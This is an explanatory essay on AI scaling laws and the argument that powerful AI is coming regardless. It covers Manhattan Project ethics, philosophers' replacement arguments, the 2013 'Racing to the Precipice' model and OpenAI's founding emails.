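# Scaling Laws and the Argument That Powerful AI Is Coming Regardless

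## What scaling laws measure and how the argument from inevitability runs

Scaling laws describe how machine-learning systems improve with size. When developers train a language model with more computing power, more text and more adjustable numbers, its errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to small models can forecast the errors of much larger ones. A team mostly from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published the best-known version in 2020. Several of its members, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, went on to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

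The same curves are now used in an argument about what AI firms should do. Performance appears to depend largely on how much computing power somebody is willing to buy. According to the argument, somebody will therefore buy enough to build AI that outdoes people at nearly all intellectual work, and no firm can prevent that by staying out of the business. A firm that takes the dangers seriously would then do better to join in than to abstain. Besides the measurements, the argument relies on claims about money, politics and the behaviour of rivals.

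### Loss and perplexity

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts internal numbers in the model to raise the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next.

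Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next correct token a probability of 0.25, the two losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the model's loss on this text is their average, 1.04. This measure is called cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat. Loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it always spread probability evenly over 50,257 tokens.

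The measure uses a logarithm because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. The model in the example gave the two-word sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, and over a whole book the product becomes too small to handle. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which can be averaged. They also give confident mistakes more weight. If the model gave the right word a probability of only 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the total.

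Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is 2.83, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Actual improvements in loss look small. In November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gave its models' losses on the company's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce important new mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

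A loss figure means little unless one knows which text it was measured on and how that text was split into tokens. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised this as an obstacle to comparing companies. Microsoft could compare its figure of 0.819 with OpenAI's only because it had the same test text and the same tokenizer, the program that does the splitting.

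No model can reach zero loss on real text, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes a constant in its loss formula for this minimum, which more compute cannot lower. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows what the minimum is for OpenAI's test text.

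### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities stand on the other side of the formula. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of tokens on which the model trains. C is the compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a pass backwards through the model to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Multiplying these six operations by N parameters and D tokens gives the total. The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the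 length of the passage the model takes in at once.

Hoffmann and colleagues give sizes and token counts for several well-known models, from which one can work out the compute:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

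A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³ operations for Gopher, so the short formula's estimate is about an eighth too low, which is close enough for most purposes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) still applies the formula to models that train on the same text several times, with D counting every repeat.

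Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as many tokens, using about the same compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose how to split it between a larger model and more text, and much of the research on scaling laws concerns that choice.

### Power laws and straight lines

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a matching factor, wherever on the scale one starts. For loss and compute the simplest version is

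L = k / Cᵃ

where k and a are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38, a smaller drop for ten times the price, and halving the original loss would take roughly a million times the original compute.

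Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log L = log k − a log C, which is a straight line with slope −a. Researchers therefore plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by a fixed factor, such as ten, instead of adding a fixed amount. A power law appears on these axes as a straight line, and a departure from it appears as a bend.

Plotting scaling laws on logarithmic axes can mislead readers, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. A steadily descending line looks like progress without diminishing returns, though each step to the right takes ten times the resources of the one before. Software that crops and rescales the axes to fit the data strengthens this impression.

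The trend cannot continue forever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data but expected it before the loss reached zero, and a minimum loss above zero, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, makes the curve flatten as it nears that minimum. "Law" is also a generous term for what are summaries of experiments. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss should fall as a power law, much as Kepler's power law for planetary orbits went unexplained for decades until Newton. Confidence in extending scaling laws comes from how well they have held so far.

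### From a falling curve to a duty to take part

The argument concerns a level of ability now commonly described by Amodei's term "powerful AI." In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

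Written out in full, the reasoning has seven steps:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings greater capability and, far enough along the curve, powerful AI.
3. Capable models are worth so much that someone will pay for the compute.
4. Nobody can stop everyone who might pay.
5. So powerful AI is coming regardless.
6. A careful developer at the frontier, among those who build the most capable systems of the day, improves the outcome.
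7. So a careful actor should take part.

Step 5 is the inevitability premise, and the inference from there to step 7 is the participation argument. People who hold the view seldom lay it out this way. In his essay, Amodei combines the first two steps by describing scaling laws as a finding about ability itself. He says that extra compute and training predictably improve nearly every mental skill his field can test. For step 3, he cites potential earnings of trillions of dollars a year. For step 4, he argues that no existing enforcement mechanism could make authoritarian governments stop. The last three steps appear in a single sentence of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, as a bet that holds "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

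Step 6 is a claim about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if an actor takes part and what would happen if it did not. A developer could run a scrupulous laboratory and still have no effect if its presence improved nothing elsewhere, or a bad effect if it made its rivals hurry. Anthropic argues that it can have a positive effect through what it calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the company tries to show that a firm can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies come to compete on safety.

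Scaling laws bear directly only on step 1. Their graphs plot loss against compute, data or model size. Step 2 needs separate evidence about how loss relates to what models can do. Pachocki offers some in the OpenAI post, where he associates fluent conversation with a loss of 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and new mathematics with 0.76. He adds that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. He also notes that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers greatly increases its abilities without changing its loss. Mowshowitz reads the same figures as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits OpenAI's progress in that period mostly to training done after pretraining. Abilities have grown as loss fell often enough to make step 2 a serious claim, but scaling laws alone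 do not establish it.

Step 3 shifts the argument from models to people. A scaling law predicts roughly what the loss will be if someone uses a given amount of compute, but whether anyone will use that much depends on investors and governments. The laws may well influence their decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that developers can typically train their largest models only once, so they need good estimates before they start, and a forecast reduces the risk for backers. The simplicity of the method gives step 4 similar indirect support. Amodei argues that a formula this simple almost emerges by itself wherever enough data and raw computation come together, which would make it hard to keep from anyone who had both. These are reasonable suggestions about how people respond to scaling laws, and testing them requires evidence about people.

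### Regardless of what?

The word "regardless" in step 5 can bear at least three meanings, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The single-actor reading is that powerful AI will come no matter what any one actor does. Business Today (2026) read Anthropic's sentence this way, reporting that the company believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company chooses to build it. Amodei makes the same claim when he writes that if one company holds back, others will build the technology "nearly as fast".

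The coalition reading is a stronger claim, that powerful AI will come whatever any achievable coalition does, including a group of companies or an alliance of governments. The claim depends heavily on which coalitions count as achievable, since everyone on Earth acting together could decline to build it. Amodei makes this kind of claim too, arguing that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.

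The fixed-course reading adds the claim that nobody can change when powerful AI arrives, who builds it first or how well they test it.

One of these readings can be true while another is false. Suppose five companies are all on course to build powerful AI in 2030. If one closes and the other four still finish in 2030, the single-actor reading is true. If the five companies and their governments could also have signed and enforced a treaty that ended the work for good, the single-actor reading is still true but the coalition reading is false. Now suppose instead that the best treaty they could have reached would have delayed the work until 2035 and required every company to admit outside testers. The coalition reading is then true, because powerful AI arrives whatever any achievable coalition does. But the fixed-course reading is false, because the arrival date and the testing depended on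 whether they signed.

Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, but this claim doesn't fix when it will arrive. In the same essay, he proposes denying chips to autocracies for a few years and using the time gained to build more carefully. By September 2026, he was calling on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

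Step 6 depends on the manner of arrival still being open. If that were fixed too, no careful developer could improve it, and the case for taking part would fail. The participation argument therefore assumes that powerful AI will arrive regardless, but that people can still affect how it arrives.

The reading the argument requires also depends on who is deciding. A company choosing alone may need only the single-actor reading, for which the evidence is how close its rivals are and how quickly they would take its place. A government, or a group of companies able to act together, cannot rely on the same premise. For them, the relevant evidence is whether they could detect violations of an agreement and enforce its terms, and how long the agreement would delay powerful AI.

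## "If I don't, someone else will": the argument before modern AI, 1939 to 2014

Physicists relied on a version of the participation argument when they began work on the atomic bomb. From the 1970s, philosophers examined the argument closely and disagreed about whether it is ever a good reason to take part in something harmful. Much of that disagreement also applies to AI.

### The German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he kept worrying that German physicists might have fewer scruples. He was in England by the summer and remained undecided until Germany overran Poland in September.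 He reasoned that if Hitler could have the bomb, the only way to stop him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. By the end of the year he was running experiments in Liverpool. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who helped draft Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, shared his fear of a German bomb.

Rotblat's argument differs a little from "if I don't, someone else will." He thought Germany might build a bomb and that a German bomb would be less dangerous if another country had one too, not that the bomb would do the same harm whoever built it. His argument therefore depended on Germany being able to build one.

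According to *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a first-person account in Times Higher Education, wrong calculations and faulty experiments had effectively finished the German bomb project as early as 1942, before the American Manhattan Project had started in earnest. The Allied physicists didn't know this. When Rotblat reached the laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944, he saw how much work the bomb required even of a country whose resources the war had barely touched, and he concluded that Germany was unlikely to manage it. He stayed for most of the year anyway because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

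Rotblat first explained publicly why he left the Manhattan Project in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In the part of that essay now online as *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how, from 1943, many of the project's scientists became less afraid of a German bomb and more afraid of what would happen after the war. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

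Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, including many who had joined because of Germany. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Those who gave it meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

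This is one man's testimony. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he pieced it together from conversations before he announced his departure and from others long afterwards. His colleagues' motives are therefore uncertain, but it is clear that the work continued after the original reason for it disappeared, and that the remaining scientists tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed.

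The single-actor reading of inevitability was true of Rotblat, since the bomb was built without him. But he had joined the project because of a belief about a rival, and that belief was false. An actor can be right that its own withdrawal would change little and still be badly wrong about the rival it is racing. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

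### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams turned the replacement argument into a story in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would otherwise go to a young chemist who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

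A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness results from them, seems bound to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams traces this verdict to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that if only outcomes matter, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the faster research even though another man carries it out.

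Williams rejects this answer on grounds of integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. A utilitarian expects him to set it aside whenever the calculation of consequences favours doing so, and that calculation depends on what other people intend to do. If the rival had been less eager to do the work, George could have kept to his principles. Williams calls it absurd to demand that someone abandon a conviction at the centre of his life because other people's plans have changed the calculation.

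Williams does not think integrity should always come first. In another example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He does not fully settle how this case differs from George's, but asks how much it matters that the people in front of Jim are real and present, while other potential victims may be hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. The people a careful AI developer hopes to protect are mostly hypothetical, like those in George's case, but there are far more of them than in Jim's.

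The comparison between George and the developer is also weaker because George does good by working slowly, while a developer that wants influence at the frontier has to keep up with its rivals. The developer therefore has to do good in another way, such as by adopting safety practices that its competitors copy.

### When someone else really would do it

Jonathan Glover defended the utilitarian side two years later in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*; Glover, 2003). He also begins with a scientist taking up weapons research, and he notes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a gas chamber overseer, since somebody else can always be found to do the job. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, saying in 2002 that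 if Britain stopped supplying arms, another country would supply them. But Glover can't reject the argument just because people put it to ugly uses, because he believes that consequences decide what is right. If an act really changes nothing, its consequences can't make it wrong.

Glover first separates "if I don't, someone else will" from another excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. But each bandit has still taken a hundred beans, and the villagers still go without lunch. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree,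 each contributor is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

The example doesn't settle the scientist's case. If one bandit stayed at home and a substitute took his place, the villagers would be just as hungry. The principle about shares applies to people whose contributions add up, but the scientist says that the total would be the same if he refused.

Glover considers the familiar reply, "What if everyone did that?" He thinks it fails once "that" is properly described as accepting a weapons post that someone equally qualified would otherwise accept. If everyone did that, the result would be the same, so the test leads to the same conclusion as looking at one person's choice. Other versions of the test ignore how people would actually behave, and following them can be disastrous. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might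 be the only one to disarm.

Glover thinks side effects offer a stronger reason to refuse the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who replaced him might never have chosen work for its usefulness. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower his colleagues' regard for weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep up a deception, and Glover doubts that people can confine lying to one part of their lives.

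Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer buy it. One person's choice can help to start a spiral or keep it going, though it is often impossible to tell where a spiral begins. A new firm in a competitive field may do the same if its competitors hurry in response.

Glover accepts that the balance may still favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family and can't find other work. Williams had also doubted that side effects could settle George's case, because few people would know what George did or be influenced by it. Both arguments allow a different answer for a prominent person, and Glover notes that it could have mattered a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell had refused. A well-known AI company is more like Russell than George, so it should consider the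 example it sets, both by warning about a technology and by building it.

Glover is less accommodating about integrity. He objects to avoiding personal wrongdoing when other people will probably suffer for it. If Jim simply can't bring himself to shoot, Glover thinks an admirable trait has too much influence over him. He has no such sympathy for a Jim who explains that he read an article by Williams before travelling to South America and so knows to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people will die. Glover and Williams ultimately disagree about whether it matters in itself who causes a harm. Better evidence about AI companies can't resolve that, though it can show how much would be lost if a company refused.

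### What people do together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts part of the replacement argument. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people, including me, can raise them by standing on a platform. If I leave, a fifth person will take my place, and I can save ten other people elsewhere. Then I should go, because staying would make me one of the rescuers but would save nobody who wouldn't be saved anyway.

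But Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judge each act alone, neither of them has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act that makes no difference may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

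He defines the set as the smallest group of people such that the harm would not have happened if all of them had acted differently. In one of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both are responsible. In another case, Y kills the man because he is about to die anyway and because killing him will save someone else's life. Y would have left him alone if X had not poisoned him, so only X is to blame, and Y has done the right thing.

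A developer using the participation argument claims to be like Y in the case where Y saves a life. It says that others have already made the danger unavoidable and that its own involvement does some good. The comparison suggests testing this claim by asking whether the developer would stop if the others did. If it would continue, it shares responsibility for the danger, and the fact that the others would have gone ahead anyway doesn't excuse it.

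Every developer might sincerely say that it is building only because the others are. Parfit has a principle for situations like this too. Someone may have chosen the best act available, given what everyone else was doing, and still not have done what they ought to do. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have produced a better outcome by acting differently, and if they could have persuaded the group to do so, they should have. For an AI company, this moves the question from the single-actor reading to the coalition reading. But a company that could not have persuaded its rivals has not failed in this duty, so a defender of the participation argument can still appeal to the difficulty of reaching an agreement.

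Parfit also warns against ignoring small probabilities when the stakes are very large. A nuclear engineer, for example, shouldn't dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Nobody can be certain that a replacement would appear, or would work as fast, so even a small chance that withdrawing would prevent a catastrophe could count heavily. So could a small chance that taking part would prevent one. The principle doesn't favour either side until someone estimates the probabilities. Philosophers kept working on these problems, and Kagan (2011) examines acts that are bad together although each seems to make no difference.

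### How replaceable is anyone?

In the 2010s the same question came up in career advice. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, argued that a person's impact in a job is only the difference between what they would achieve and what their replacement would. MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. Some concluded that taking a harmful job did little harm, because somebody else would have taken it.

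The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had helped to spread the idea, later objected to how people were using it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it appears, not that it is zero, so in most circumstances the argument doesn't excuse direct harm. People often treat "others would do it too" as if it meant "others would do it just as well, just as soon, with the same results", but participation is harmless only if the second claim is true.

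In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn adds that some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who joins makes the firm bigger rather than taking another applicant's place. For AI, this raises the question of whether a new developer replaces a less careful one or adds another competitor.

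### From eventual technology to a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a very general form of the inevitability premise, which he called the technological completion conjecture, in *The future of humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) and elsewhere. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, if efforts to develop science and technology continue.

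The "if" clause makes the prediction conditional on people continuing to do research, which is a fairly weak condition. Research would continue even if people abandoned one technology, so the conjecture implies that someone would eventually develop that technology too. The conjecture has no deadline, so it can still be true even though societies have left some feasible technologies alone for decades. It also offers little guidance to a company making decisions now, because it is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2030 or in 2530. It therefore doesn't support Amodei's claim that others would build it nearly as fast.

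*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

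A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, µ and e both equal 1, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth roughly 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses about 0.005, because disaster becomes slightly more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so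 the team cuts safety, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The general solution when nobody has any information is

s = µ / (en)

or s = 1 if that would come to more than 1. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ equal to 1, they give the following risks of disaster:

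| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to cut corners. If all the capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team gives a safety level of only 0.3. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to having no information, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws later gave developers a way to forecast some of the return on those resources, which in this model could increase the danger.

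Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters far more than risk-taking. In a larger field, a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win. With e at 1 and µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts of real disasters. They still pose a problem for the claim that a careful developer improves the outcome by joining. With µ and e at 1 and no information, adding a fifth team raises the risk of disaster from 75% to 80%. But all the teams in the model want equally to avoid a disaster, whereas the participation argument is usually about rivals who take the danger less seriously.

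Armstrong and colleagues did not work out that situation, but their rules can be applied to it. Suppose the only existing team takes no precautions, so that disaster is certain if it wins, and a newcomer cares only about preventing disaster. With µ at 1, the newcomer would never win if it insisted on total safety. Its best choice is a safety level of one third, which lowers the risk only from 100% to about 93%. With µ at 4, its best choice is total safety, which lowers the risk to 72%. The good a careful newcomer can do therefore depends heavily on whether it can win through skill without giving up its precautions.

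No team in the model can decline to race, and one of them always builds the AI. Outside the equations, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could change the race by merging, building trust or sharing discoveries, and that with enough coordination they could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow.

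## OpenAI's founding: the premise before the evidence, 2015 to 2019

The 2013 race model assumes a fixed number of teams, but in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was thinking about starting another. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and in December they and a group of researchers announced OpenAI.

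The exchange became public because Musk later sued Altman and the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the court exhibits and the messages that OpenAI published in its own defence. The record is partial because both sides were trying to win a case and the founders also talked in person and by phone.

Altman's claim is about humanity as a whole, which makes it at least as strong as the coalition reading of the inevitability premise. He gave no argument or date for it in the email. His plan required a weaker claim, that Google would continue whether or not he started a rival, and it also required the outcome to depend on who developed powerful AI first. He promised that the project would "aggressively support" all regulation, so he apparently thought governments could affect the outcome too.

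### Fear of DeepMind

Google had recently bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that many people thought was ahead of everyone else. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

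Musk worried more about power than about accidents. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to him that he and another founder, Greg Brockman, shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), the founders' term for roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI. Musk still held this view at the end of 2018, when he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, according to the unredacted text in Internal Tech Emails. The released emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted a dictatorship. As with Rotblat, the case for joining relied on a belief about a rival. If every laboratory follows Musk's rule of overestimating competitors, each will hurry more than it needs to.

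The argument for building a rival to Google also gave the founders grounds to distrust whoever ended up in charge of the rival. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman told him that since OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, it should not adopt a structure that would let him become the dictator. Musk ended the talks the same day.

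OpenAI's founders were worried about competition from China as well as Google. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues a news article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a plan for OpenAI to go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project.

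### What the founders knew about compute

None of the founders had a scaling law for language models in 2015, and their views about what would produce AGI changed quickly. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He thought big clusters of machines were worth having, though they mattered less than talented people. He added that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

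By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. The next month he argued that neural networks, among the oldest ideas in AI, had started to work once hardware was fast enough, so past failures might all have been failures of hardware. He thought that several ideas were still missing, but that researchers with enough compute would find them, much as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

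This argument from history is weaker than one based on a measured curve. Training a larger model can show that a curve's forecasts are wrong, but Sutskever's account of the past could support almost any forecast. He concluded from it that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. Three years later, only the chatbots were close, with GPT-3. He also expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware.

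The founders did have some direct evidence that compute helped, because their program for the video game Dota 2 played better as they gave it more machines. In January 2018 Brockman described self-play, in which copies of a program improve by competing against each other, as OpenAI's credible path. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that month that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He wrote that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s and that any laboratory could copy a published improvement almost at once.

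The founders came to believe in scale before anyone had measured its effect on language models, and they expected it to help mainly with games and robots. They were right that compute was important. But Altman had already decided in 2015 that AI was unstoppable, when OpenAI's future chief scientist still thought ideas mattered more than computing power. The measurements published in 2020 therefore can't have been the source of Altman's belief.

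### One more competitor

OpenAI's critics first objected to its openness. The founders planned to spread AI as widely as possible so that no single group would control it. In a draft reply to *Wired*, Brockman argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of the launch, objected that this works only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. If an AI could go quickly from below human ability to far above it, the first one to do so might be too powerful for anyone to keep in check, and publishing the research would help careless people build it.

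Someone forwarded the article to Musk, and Sutskever conceded much of its point. He replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, partly because it helped with recruitment. Keeping the science secret addresses the worry about careless builders but weakens Brockman's safeguard, since it makes rivals of similar ability less likely.

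Ben Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, went further and objected to the laboratory's existence. He argued that when DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop and check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous, but that it could not do so with a credible competitor close behind. In his view, OpenAI therefore made DeepMind more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, and the published results made it easier for other groups to join the race. Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In that case, he objected that OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from research on controlling such systems.

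Commenters beneath the post defended OpenAI. One argued that a monopoly on AI was the greater danger, and that OpenAI made Google less likely to gain an unbeatable first-mover advantage. Another expected OpenAI to do the most good by influencing the culture of AI research. A third thought the race to worry about was between secret American and Chinese government projects, which would go ahead with or without OpenAI. Someone replied that a settlement would still be easier to negotiate with fewer plausible competitors.

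Much of this disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. The race model supports Ben Hoffman's view, because a lone team has no rival to outrun and can take every precaution, but the model covers only accidents. Musk and Altman also feared an AI that worked perfectly for the wrong owner. Anyone who considers misuse of this kind a large danger and accidents unlikely has a reason to want a second laboratory. That reason is weaker for someone who believes, as Musk did, that accidents could also be catastrophic.

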